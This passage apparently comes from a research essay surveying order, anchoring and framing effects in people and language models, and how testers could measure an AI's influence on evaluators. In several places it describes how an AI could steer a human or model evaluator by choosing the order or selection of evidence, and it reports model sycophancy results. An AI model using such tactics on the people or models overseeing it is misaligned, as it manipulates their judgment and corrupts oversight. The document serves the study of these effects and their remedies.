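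One way to compare such results is to divide the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors. Here, anchors 55 apart produced estimates 20 apart, or 36%. People who ignored the wheel would score 0%, and people who repeated its number would score 100%.

Large replications have found anchoring effects. In the Many Labs project (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues tested four anchoring questions on 6,344 people in 36 samples and found larger effects than the original study. But the anchors gave participants some information about the answers. The researchers told some participants that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away. Both statements are true, so someone who didn't know the distance could sensibly use either as a hint. The wheel is a better test of whether irrelevant numbers affect judgment. Merely seeing a number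 may not be enough to cause anchoring. David Shanks and colleagues (2020) found little sign that numbers in the surroundings, such as one in a product's name, influence what people expect to pay.

Arbitrary numbers can affect how much people will pay for things, as well as their guesses about facts. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and they were just as consistent in valuing a rare wine above an ordinary one.

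In another experiment, participants heard an unpleasant noise and said whether they would listen to it again for a set payment, which was 10 cents for one group and 50 cents for the other. They then named the lowest payment they would accept to listen to noises of different lengths. The groups asked for about 40 and 60 cents on average, a difference half as large as the gap between the anchors. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people know roughly how one experience compares with another but are unsure what any of them is worth in money. The first number sets the general level of their later answers, which are consistent with one another.

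This pattern makes arbitrary influence hard to detect by looking for inconsistencies. If an evaluator took their first estimate of a better database's value from an AI's opening remark, they could still value ten related projects in sensible proportion to one another. An auditor comparing those ten values would find no contradiction. To see the problem, the auditor would need to compare them with the values given by a second evaluator who started from a different number.

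The effect on prices is less reliable than the original figures suggest. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much weaker effect. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, covering studies of what people would pay or accept, still found a moderate effect overall. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from anchors in one direction only. A rival explanation is that considering an anchor brings to mind reasons why it might be right.

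### Does expertise help?

A judge who has sentenced hundreds of thieves has much more to go on than a student guessing about an unfamiliar subject, who may have little except the anchor. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether anchors also affect legal professionals. In one experiment, 52 legal professionals in Germany read about a shoplifter and rolled a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in months. The dice were loaded to total either 3 or 9. The average sentence was 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9. That gap is 42% of the difference between the anchors, slightly more than with the wheel of fortune.

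A judge could learn something about a case from a real prosecutor's demand, but these participants had set the demand themselves by rolling dice. Englich and colleagues found that experience did not reduce the effect across their studies. They also found that a high demand made incriminating arguments come to mind more easily, which supports the explanation that anchors change what people think about. The experiments were small, and real judges hear much longer arguments. A 2021 meta-analysis by Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues found an anchoring effect across studies of legal decisions, though it shrank after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

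Experience has helped auditors more. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) found that audit experience reduced recency. But in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, 57 auditors read two favourable and two unfavourable findings about a company's internal controls, with either pair first, and their judgments still showed recency.

Philosophers should be a hard test of the claim that order effects are universal, since they practise comparing arguments and often know the standard examples by heart. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman compared how professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judged pairs of moral cases, including two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to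 push someone into its path. People tend to judge switching the trolley more harshly if they have just considered pushing someone.

The order of the cases affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups. It also affected which general principles they accepted afterwards, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be worse to harm someone as a means than as a foreseen side effect. This is troubling for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. If the first case affects both, the resulting views may fit together well and still depend on which case came first.

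Schwitzgebel and Cushman returned to the question in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), using trolley cases and a version of the disease problem. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This reduced neither the order effects nor the framing effects. Philosophers who said they were familiar with the problems, had settled opinions about them, or specialized in those issues were no less susceptible to the effects.

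The 2015 study gave people only a short pause to reflect during an online survey, so it doesn't show what months of work on the same cases would do. But it is strong evidence against the more modest hope that people can protect themselves from a bias by knowing about it and stopping to think. The philosophers who specialized in these issues had, in a sense, been reflecting on them for years.

### Stable judgments and reasonable changes of mind

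Other researchers think philosophers have made too much of these results. Jennifer Wright, in *On Intuitional Stability* (2010), found that order changed people's verdicts about unclear cases but not clear ones. People were also more confident about the verdicts that stayed the same, so they could partly tell which ones were stable. Joshua Knobe (2021) reviewed a wider range of experiments and concluded that philosophical intuitions are "surprisingly stable" across both situations and groups of people.

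These findings are compatible with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's. Researchers looking for order effects choose cases that pull people both ways, and a large effect on those cases is no reason to expect one everywhere. A hospital evaluator will probably reject a plan to shred all paper records, whatever the order of presentation. But people rarely need an AI's help with cases that clear, and plans that divide careful evaluators are likely to be more like the trolley problem.

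Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object on different grounds in *Ordering Effects, Updating Effects, and the Specter of Global Skepticism* (2017). Someone who judges the switch after the push has considered one more case than someone who judges the switch first. If the push taught them something, their judgment of the switch should reflect it. Horne and Livengood call this an updating effect. They count a difference as a real order effect only if people who have considered both cases still disagree because of the order, and they think the evidence for such effects is weak. They add that if sensitivity to order discredited a source of judgment, it would discredit memory, perception and testimony too.

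The distinction is sound, and many experiments are flawed because they record each verdict as the case appears and never ask again. Like the hospital evaluator who is at 0.80 after hearing only about the rehearsal, their subjects answer before they have seen everything. But the distinction doesn't account for all the evidence. The physicians, the students judging criminal cases and Sarnoff's card players all gave their final answers after seeing everything. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers had seen all the cases before they answered the questions about principles. And a specialist on the trolley problem is unlikely to have learned much from seeing the push case a minute before the switch case.

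Listeners may also have good reasons to react badly to a weak argument that comes first. In an experiment from *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021), a speaker who wanted a listener to give a particular answer had to show them one of five sticks. The listener then judged whether the five sticks averaged more than 5 inches. A 6-inch stick is evidence for "longer", but if the speaker wants that answer and would show the longest stick first, it also implies that the other four are no longer than 6 inches.

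Weak evidence backfired only among listeners who expected speakers to show their strongest stick. In the best-fitting mixture of models, a model of people reasoning about the speaker's motives received 99% of the weight for those listeners and only 10% for the rest. Barnett and colleagues also tested a version of the belief-adjustment model in which evidence counts against a claim if it falls short of some minimum strength. It fitted almost as well as the model based on motives, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The link between people's expectations and their reactions is therefore better evidence for the social explanation than the comparison of model fits.

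So an AI might lower a sensible evaluator's opinion of the plan by opening with a minor advantage of the database, even though the same advantage might do no harm if mentioned later. This kind of information leakage can't explain the order effects in the card experiment, because nobody chose the order of the cards to persuade anyone.

### Choosing one's own order

In all these studies, someone else controlled how the evidence was presented. People might do better if they could choose this themselves. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) gave more than 9,000 participants the role of an adviser with a possible conflict of interest, and let most of them choose the order in which they saw their information.

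The adviser had to recommend one of two products to a client who knew nothing about them. Product A paid $2 with probability 0.6. Product B paid $2 with probability 0.8 or 0.4, each equally likely. The adviser saw one random draw from B, worth $2 or nothing, and also learned which product would earn them a 15-cent commission. A draw of nothing lowers the chance that B's probability is 0.8 from 1/2 to 1/4. B is then worth $1.00 to the client on average, compared with $1.20 for A, so an adviser with a commission on B has to choose between the client's interest and their own.

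In a first experiment, 299 advisers were randomly assigned to learn about the commission before or after the draw. All knew both facts when they made the recommendation.

| Share recommending the product with the commission | Commission first | Draw first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The draw favoured the other product | 79% | 62% |
| The draw favoured the same product | 89% | 86% |

The order made a difference of 17 points when the adviser could gain from misreading the evidence, and hardly any when they couldn't. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia think that people pay more attention to whatever they see first, and that an adviser who already knows about the commission finds it easier to discount an inconvenient draw. Advisers' reported beliefs partly support this. Among advisers who got the order they chose, those who learned about the commission first responded less to the draw than those who saw the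 draw first, but they also responded less to welcome draws.

When the choice was free, 55% of the online participants wanted to see the commission first and 45% wanted to see the draw first. Among people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law, the proportions were reversed. When only one order carried a price of 5 cents, a third of the commission, 41% paid to see the commission first if that was the priced order, and 30% paid to see the draw first if that was. People who chose different orders seem to have wanted different things. Among those who chose the draw first, 41% of the online participants and 53% of the professionals said they wanted to limit bias, compared with 5% and 7% of those who chose the commission first. In a later task, people who had chosen the draw first were also more likely to choose not to learn about the commission until they had given their advice.

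The researchers did not always give advisers the order they asked for, so they could separate the effect of the order from the kind of person who asks for it. When advisers got the order they wanted and faced a conflict, those who had asked to see the commission first recommended the commissioned product 19.5 points more often. When they got the opposite order, the gap vanished because two effects of roughly 10 points each cancelled out. Seeing the commission first raised self-serving advice in both groups, and advisers who had asked to see it first gave more of such advice in either order.

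Choosing to see the draw first could therefore help advisers who wanted to stay honest, but only if they actually saw it first. Raising the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold did not significantly change the effect of the order. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia take the demand for each order as a sign that many people foresee its effect. One of their tests of this is weak, though. When they cut the commission to 1 cent, only 13% asked to see the commission first, but doing so still cost 5 cents, so most people had a simpler reason to decline.

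The hospital evaluator might have a similar interest in the outcome. If their department would receive extra staff along with the new database, they could ask to hear about the staff first and then find the rehearsal more convincing than they otherwise would, without anyone manipulating them. Letting evaluators choose the order of the evidence takes that control away from the AI, but about half of the people in these experiments chose an order that made convenient conclusions easier to reach.

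### What kind of care works

Trying harder to be fair does little to reduce bias. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite findings. People rated the study that agreed with them as better, and their original views grew stronger. Telling some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have made the same evaluation if the same study had found the opposite, and in that group the bias disappeared.

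Researchers call this technique "consider the opposite", and it also reduces the effect of anchors. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) took an old car to 60 German mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth, after mentioning a value of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The experts' estimates averaged 2,520 marks after the low anchor and 3,563 after the high one, a gap equal to 47% of the difference between the anchors. When the researchers first asked what might be wrong with the suggested value, the averages were 2,783 and 3,130, and the gap fell to 16% of that difference. The experts had the car in front of them in both conditions, and the question made them use what they already knew.

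Supplying missing context can have a similar effect. Auditors usually give too much weight to the last finding they read, but *"Order Effects" Revisited* found that this recency effect shrank significantly when the findings were dated and presented out of chronological order. The auditors could then follow the company's history instead of the order of the file. By contrast, significant recency remained in the 1993 study of consistent and inconsistent evidence, even though people received training meant to help them understand the task.

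Showing people all the evidence at once removes these effects in some cases but not others. Full descriptions removed the framing effect in Kühberger's version of the disease problem, but Pinsker's investors still showed recency when they received all their items together. In an additional test by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, advisers who saw the commission and the draw on the same screen behaved much like those who had seen the commission first. Presenting everything together can supply a description that one wording leaves out, but it can't stop evaluators from reading the evidence in light of what they hope to find. To prevent that, the advisers had to form a view of the draw before they learned about the commission.

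The effects shrink most when people already have relevant knowledge that the order or framing of the evidence has kept out of mind, and something specific prompts them to use it. Pauses, rewards for accuracy, familiarity with the bias and good intentions have reduced the effects much less. The effects persist most in hard moral cases, where a person may be able to argue equally well for either answer, and in the minority of Sarnoff's participants who overreacted to the last card while all the others were still on the screen.

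Even the better remedies remove only part of the effect. If considering the opposite worked as well on the hospital evaluator as it did on the car experts, it would remove about two-thirds of the gap in the belief-adjustment example. The endpoints would move from 0.32 and 0.68 to about 0.44 and 0.56, so a hospital that approved every plan above 0.50 would still approve the plan at one endpoint and reject it at the other.

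## How strong the effects are in language models

A hospital that doubted its human evaluators could ask a language model to judge the plan instead. Companies already use models to review code, moderate posts and grade answers, so an AI will often explain its work to another model. The AI could exploit any order effects in that model too.

Testers might also set the standard for the informed-judgment test by asking a model what a particular evaluator would conclude if fully informed. An order or framing effect in the model would then shift the standard that testers use to measure the AI's influence.

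*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested such predictions by giving models real participants' initial beliefs and having them simulate how those beliefs would change. The wording of the topic had no significant effect on how much the people changed their minds, but it significantly affected the simulations by Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, each on at least one topic. In one comparison, Claude's simulated beliefs moved by −0.50 under one wording and −0.13 under the other, while the people's moved by −0.43 and −0.36.

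### Two reports that disagree

*What Counts as Evidence?* tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which two sources disagree, for example about where something is or who has custody of it. The models had to choose which report to support, although nothing in the scenario settled who was right. The researchers varied the order of the reports in the text independently of the order of the events, so a report's position did not indicate which event happened later. They measured the order effect as the change in how often a model chose an answer when the report supporting it came first instead of second. A positive number means primacy and a negative one means recency.

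| Model | Order effect (percentage points) | Effect of making the event later (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | −0.2 | 99.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +1.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.3 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | +5.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −8.2 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −13.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +20.8 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −28.1 | 69.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | +39.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43.7 | 52.3 |

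These figures come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. GPT-6 Sol almost always changed its choice when the researchers changed which event came later, and always did when they swapped the two sources' records of past accuracy. It seems to resolve such conflicts by firm rules, so that order has little effect on its choice. That is a good reason to trust it with conflicting reports of this kind, but there is no comparable rule for the hospital's choice between better records and two days on paper.

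An average over scenarios can also hide a larger effect in some of them. GPT-5.4's average of −13.8 combines an effect of −1.7 when the event was early with one of −26.0 when it was late, so a test using only early events would have found almost no effect of order. GPT-6 Sol's effects were 0.0 and −0.3, so its small average doesn't come from two large effects cancelling out.

Order effects also appear in different tasks. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that scientific evidence moves a model's stated probability further when it comes first, both before and after training that rewards accurate probabilities. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models stayed closer to what they already believed when the supporting half of a balanced set of evidence came first. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), the beliefs of a model playing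 a paediatrician about a diagnosis depended on the order in which it met a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a rheumatologist. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), the order of observations changed the final state of a language model but not that of a standard statistical model given the same observations.

### Position bias, changed verdicts and chance

A model can favour neither position on average and still change its verdict in most individual cases. The clearest example comes from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which tested 20 set-ups, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Reversing the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. The 15 disputes came from appeal courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and the judges had split on every one.

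| Set-up | Winner changed | First party won | Changes to expect from chance (rough estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 51.3% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 43.5% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 21% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 40% |

The figures imply that GPT-5 nano sided with whichever party came first in about 30% of the disputes it judged, and with whichever came second in about 28%. These nearly cancel out, so it chose the first party about half the time and would have passed a check for average position bias. Mistral sided with whichever party came second in about 32% of disputes, and with whichever came first in only 3%.

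Some of these changes would have happened without any reordering, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers measured how often each model gave its usual answer when the prompt contained no arguments. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree in about 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or 6%, of cases. The last column of the table gives this estimate for each set-up. Claude's 18% is well above its estimate, so order almost certainly affects its answers. Gemini's 11% is below its estimate and could be entirely due to chance. The estimates are rough because adding two good arguments to the prompt might make a model more or less consistent, so running each order twice would be a better control.

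*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* tested three models that return a choice or a score without written reasoning. Repeating a request unchanged altered at most 3.2% of their choices on average, and at most 0.08% for one of them, Perplexity Decider. Despite this consistency, Perplexity changed its choice for 40.4% of joke pairs when a note saying that 80% of readers preferred one joke was moved to the other.

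Perplexity's position bias changed direction with the task. Placing a text first raised its probability of being chosen by 4.6 points when the model judged humour, but lowered it by 4.4 points when the model judged helpfulness. Pooling the two tasks would have made the model look unbiased.

### The same probabilities, different diagnoses

In all these experiments, the model saw all the evidence before it answered. Doctors often have to decide whether they have seen enough, and *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same problem. Each of 1,050 cases, taken from published medical reports, revealed about 26 observations one at a time. After each observation, the model could wait or end the case by submitting one of ten diagnoses. Three other AI models had marked the earliest point at which the evidence ruled out every diagnosis but the correct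 one.

The researchers then reordered only the observations before that point. Depending on the model, this changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, meaning that the two runs ended in different diagnoses or only one produced a diagnosis. Yet when both runs were still going at the marked point, the models' probabilities for the ten diagnoses were nearly the same, with an average difference between 0.009 and 0.044 on a measure where 0 means identical.

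The order of evidence can change when a model acts even if it barely changes the model's confidence. Suppose the hospital evaluator approves the plan as soon as their confidence reaches 0.75. With the numbers from the Bayesian example, they would reach 0.80 and approve at once if the rehearsal came first. If the paper records came first, they would finish at 0.67 and never approve.

Early submission can't explain every difference, because some outcomes differed even when both runs had reached the marked point with similar probabilities. A model close to its threshold may submit in one run but wait in the other, possibly until the evidence runs out. Some of the disagreement may also reflect general instability. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues inserted either a repeated observation or irrelevant text into a case. Neither added new information, but the model's next response differed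 between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

A tester who reads only a model's probabilities could find them almost independent of order even while an AI that controlled the order was changing a large share of the decisions.

### Earlier scores, verdicts and cases

Models that evaluate work often see its history. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was good enough to accept. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a false previous score, a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell by 0.71 on average and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed.

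In the cases the researchers examined closely, most of the shift came from adding a low score at all, and changing the random score from one low value to another had much less effect. This differs from the wheel of fortune experiment, where people's estimates followed the number they saw. It also makes the models' reaction easier to defend, because they couldn't know the score was random, and a text that has failed once is more likely to be poor. But Kapetanovic and colleagues also found that neither telling a model to disregard the information nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the total effect.

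A model's earlier verdicts on other items can have a similar influence. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of answers that were 90% "yes" or 90% "no". The earlier answers pulled the next one towards the majority by about five percentage points on average. The pull was roughly twice as strong on items the model was unsure about. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. An evaluator model that has just rejected several unrelated plans may therefore be a little less likely to approve the hospital's plan.

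Similar past cases can have a much larger effect on close decisions. In one example from *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), a customer asks for a refund on a computer game after an update removed an advertised feature. The customer has played for three hours, and the policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw three nearly identical past cases before deciding. It approved the refund in none of six tries when those cases were recorded as denied, and in all six when they were recorded as approved. Across three models and two sets of policies, switching the recorded decisions changed the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points.

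The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. Perhaps a request looks weaker beside stronger ones. The effect doesn't seem to be a correction of earlier mistakes, because it was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied. An AI that chose which past database moves to show the hospital's evaluator could use both effects by picking approved moves that were riskier than its own.

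A model's own first answer is a less predictable anchor. In the legal study, models also gave a verdict without hearing any arguments and were then given an argument against it. With the larger thinking budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials when it saw only the argument, but in 55% when it also saw its first answer and the argument came as a user's reply. For GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning, the rate fell from 17% to 11%. The researchers attribute Claude's reaction to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

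### Wording and format

A model should prefer the same text whether it is asked "which is better?" or "which is worse?" Clef Flash, another model in *Presentation Sensitivity*, agreed with human preferences between summaries 23 points less often when asked which was worse. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) found that the tone of a request affects how strictly models judge a document's relevance.

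The format of the evidence can matter as much as its wording. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions along with a passage of text and a few database entries, such as a film linked to the city where it was shot. On simple questions, GPT-5.1 scored 90 out of 100 when the two sources agreed, 68 when the passage was wrong, and 47 when the database entries were wrong. Models that answered directly tended to rely on the database entries, but asking them to reason step by step could make them rely more on the passage.

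The effect of a user's disagreement depends on how the user expresses it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separates this effect from chance by comparing each reply to an objection with a control run that was identical but for the objection. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini reversed itself 38 points more often than in the control when a fairly confident user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when a user mildly questioned its answer without giving an opinion. Across models, susceptibility to one kind of objection barely predicted susceptibility to the other.

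### Models and people on the same task

Few experiments give models and people exactly the same problem. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeated a study in which people read that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They then learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated the probability that this person was the doctor. Some were asked first how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, and others were asked last. The effect of the order was .74 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, .54 for GPT-4o and .33 for people, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

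Those numbers measure how consistently one order produces higher answers, not how much higher the answers are, so they make the models look far worse than people. Claude gave 100% every time in the first order, and its median answer in the second was 95%. People's answers vary more, so the same five-point difference would produce a smaller number for them. Both models are also old now.

Other comparisons between models and people give mixed results. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite work by Cheung and colleagues in which reframing moral decisions shifted models' responses by 45% and people's by 5%. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found a median anchoring effect of 7 points in six small models, compared with 20 points in the original wheel-of-fortune experiment. According to the paper, these figures shouldn't be compared directly, because the models answered several questions and the people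 only one.

The design of a test can also affect whether researchers find anchoring. To demonstrate this, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) constructed 2,430 versions of one anchoring test by varying things like the model, the question and the way the anchor appears. There is good evidence that models, like people, are sensitive to order and wording, but not enough to say whether they are generally more or less sensitive than people are.

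### Remedies

The simplest remedy for order effects is to run both orders and combine the answers. If the model gives a probability, averaging the two cancels a fixed preference for one position. If it gives only a verdict, the tester can accept only verdicts that are the same in both orders. In the legal disputes, this rule would have accepted a verdict from Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89% of cases but from GPT-5 nano in only 42%.

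With more than two items, testers can average over a random sample of orders. If a model's probability of approving the hospital plan varied across orders with a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 25 random orders would typically be within about 0.03 of the average over all orders. But testers should also report the spread, because an average of 0.60 could come from a model that gives a probability of 0.60 in every order or from one whose probability ranges from 0.40 to 0.80.

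Shuffling removes a bias only if opposite influences are equally strong. Temkit found that a run of "no" answers had about 1.5 times the effect of a run of "yes" answers, and that a history with equal numbers of each still pushed models towards "no". Starting a new conversation for each item avoids the problem. Shuffling the medical observations also wouldn't stop a model from submitting too soon.

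Restating the evidence helped two models a great deal and made a third worse. The researchers behind *What Counts as Evidence?* added different kinds of text to the end of the original scenarios. The sizes of the order effects over all 500 scenarios, in percentage points, were:

| Text added to the scenario | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant material of similar length | 16.0 | 11.7 |
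| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| The same facts, organized by source | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Irrelevant text accounted for more than half of the improvement in both larger models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, however, it increased the order effect by about 18 points, and restating the facts increased it by about 10. One possible explanation is that the larger models favoured whichever report came last, and the added text meant that neither report was last. The 9B model already favoured the first report, so the same change would have made its bias worse. A shift of 15 to 26 points towards the first report would account for the effect of the irrelevant text in all three models. If this explanation is right, the irrelevant text offset one bias with another, and a hospital that copied the method without testing it on its own model could increase the order effect.

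Having a model record the evidence before it judges can make its verdicts depend more on order. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compare 1,500 pairs of answers. Under the "evidence lock", the model first wrote down the relevant strengths and errors without choosing a winner, and a second run then chose using only those notes. Compared with a single run that did both, the lock made verdicts more likely to change when the answers swapped places, by 9.5 points for Claude and 8.0 for GPT-5. It also reduced agreement with human preferences, by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5.

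Singh suggests that the notes may leave out distinctions or preserve a slant from the original order, and the model can't check them against the original evidence in the second run. The extra run also adds another chance for random variation, which may explain part of the rise in inconsistency. Asking for structured evidence in a single run did not clearly change order sensitivity. In the Qwen experiment, the restatements that worked were added to the original evidence, whereas the lock replaced the evidence with a summary. A hospital that wants a written record should therefore let the evaluator reread the original reports before deciding.

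The largest improvement came from controlling when the models could answer. Feng and colleagues built a system that kept the complete patient record, looked up findings that distinguish similar diseases, and asked the model in a separate run whether the evidence favoured the proposed diagnosis. It then checked that every quotation supporting the diagnosis appeared in the record. Across five models, the system cut the share of diagnoses that changed after reordering from 28.5–44.5% to 0.9–4.5%. Accuracy rose by at least 12 points in every model.

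In all these cases, the evidence eventually ruled out every diagnosis but one, so the system could wait until then. The hospital evaluator could wait to hear both facts, which would prevent a premature approval, but neither fact rules out approval or rejection. Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't depend on waiting, in which models listed every answer the evidence might support and explained the case for each before choosing one. This improved accuracy for most models, though again on questions with known answers.

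### Are stronger models steadier?

On questions with a checkable answer, stronger models give consistent answers once they have seen the decisive evidence, but so do some much weaker ones. When the scenarios in *What Counts as Evidence?* included a trusted record that settled the dispute, Qwen3.5-27B answered every question correctly, even though it had the largest order effect when nothing settled the dispute. Accuracy on questions with clear answers is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles open ones.

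Order also affects models that must decide when to stop and answer, even when there is a correct answer. Without the verification system, reordering the evidence changed Claude Opus 4.8's outcome in 44.5% of medical cases, compared with 28.5% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Opus often waited too long, and in 60% of the original cases it never answered.

Stronger models look steadier on open questions, though the evidence is limited. In the legal disputes, reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials for the large proprietary models and in 22% to 58% for the small ones. Part of this gap is because the larger models tend to vary less from run to run. Among three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, the order effect fell from 44 points in the oldest to 28 in the next and 8 in the newest, so models can become steadier without getting larger. But the effect doesn't always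 shrink with capability, since GPT-5.4 had a larger one than the newest of these Qwen models.

A good result on one task also may not carry over to another. Kimi-K2.6 had an average order effect of only 1 point in the conflicting reports, but reordering changed 32% of its medical outcomes. Although the two figures measure different things, a hospital that saw only the first would have been too confident in the model.

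Models are easiest to sway on the most difficult decisions. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate. Huang and Zhang found that stating an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on moral questions where a model's own answers were split than on questions it always answered the same way. On the ten questions where Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to an even split, the opinion made it reverse its answer 92 points more often. The opinion didn't sway Claude Opus 5, even on the questions where its answers were closest to an even split.

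Those experiments tested disagreement, not order, but Temkit's results suggest that uncertainty also makes models more sensitive to what came earlier. An average over mostly easy questions will therefore understate how far an AI could steer an evaluator model on a plan that careful people disagree about. Opus 5's steadiness would help the hospital keep a good verdict, but it would make a bad verdict just as hard to change.

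## Do more evidence and longer reflection bring different paths together?

Most experiments on order and framing last minutes and use a handful of facts, so they don't show whether the differences would persist with more evidence and longer reflection. Carlsmith allows that all reasonable ways of reflecting might converge. If they do, an evaluator who approves the hospital plan after one briefing and rejects it after another has stopped too early. The informed-judgment test could then use the verdict that both paths would eventually reach.

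### When opinions have to merge

The best argument for this hope is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*. It concerns two people who start with different probabilities, see the same endless series of observations, and update by conditionalization. If neither completely rules out anything the other thinks might happen, each can be certain that their predictions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink towards zero.

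Order makes no difference to someone who has conditionalized all along, so the theorem isn't directly about order. But it could help an evaluator whose first briefing had a lasting effect, because that effect would act like a different starting probability, which later evidence could outweigh. Suppose two evaluators heard the same facts in opposite orders and finished at 0.68 and 0.32, as in the belief-adjustment example, and that these are their probabilities that weekend moves are reliable. Reliable means that 90% succeed, and the only alternative they consider is that 60% do. From now on both conditionalize on the records of past moves. Each success multiplies their odds that the moves are reliable by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each failure by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

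| Records read | Began at 0.68 | Began at 0.32 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10, with 9 successes | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 20, with 18 successes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 40, with 36 successes | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

When there are many records, this is a good reason not to worry much about who spoke first. But the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement by any particular number of records. If the hospital approves moves at 0.90 and has only ten records, the two evaluators still disagree about what to do.

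Whether they come to agree also depends on how they update. If they kept using the belief-adjustment rule with items of strength 0.6, an unfavourable record would always leave them below 0.4 and a favourable one above 0.6. They could read the same million records and still disagree if one read an unfavourable record last and the other a favourable one.

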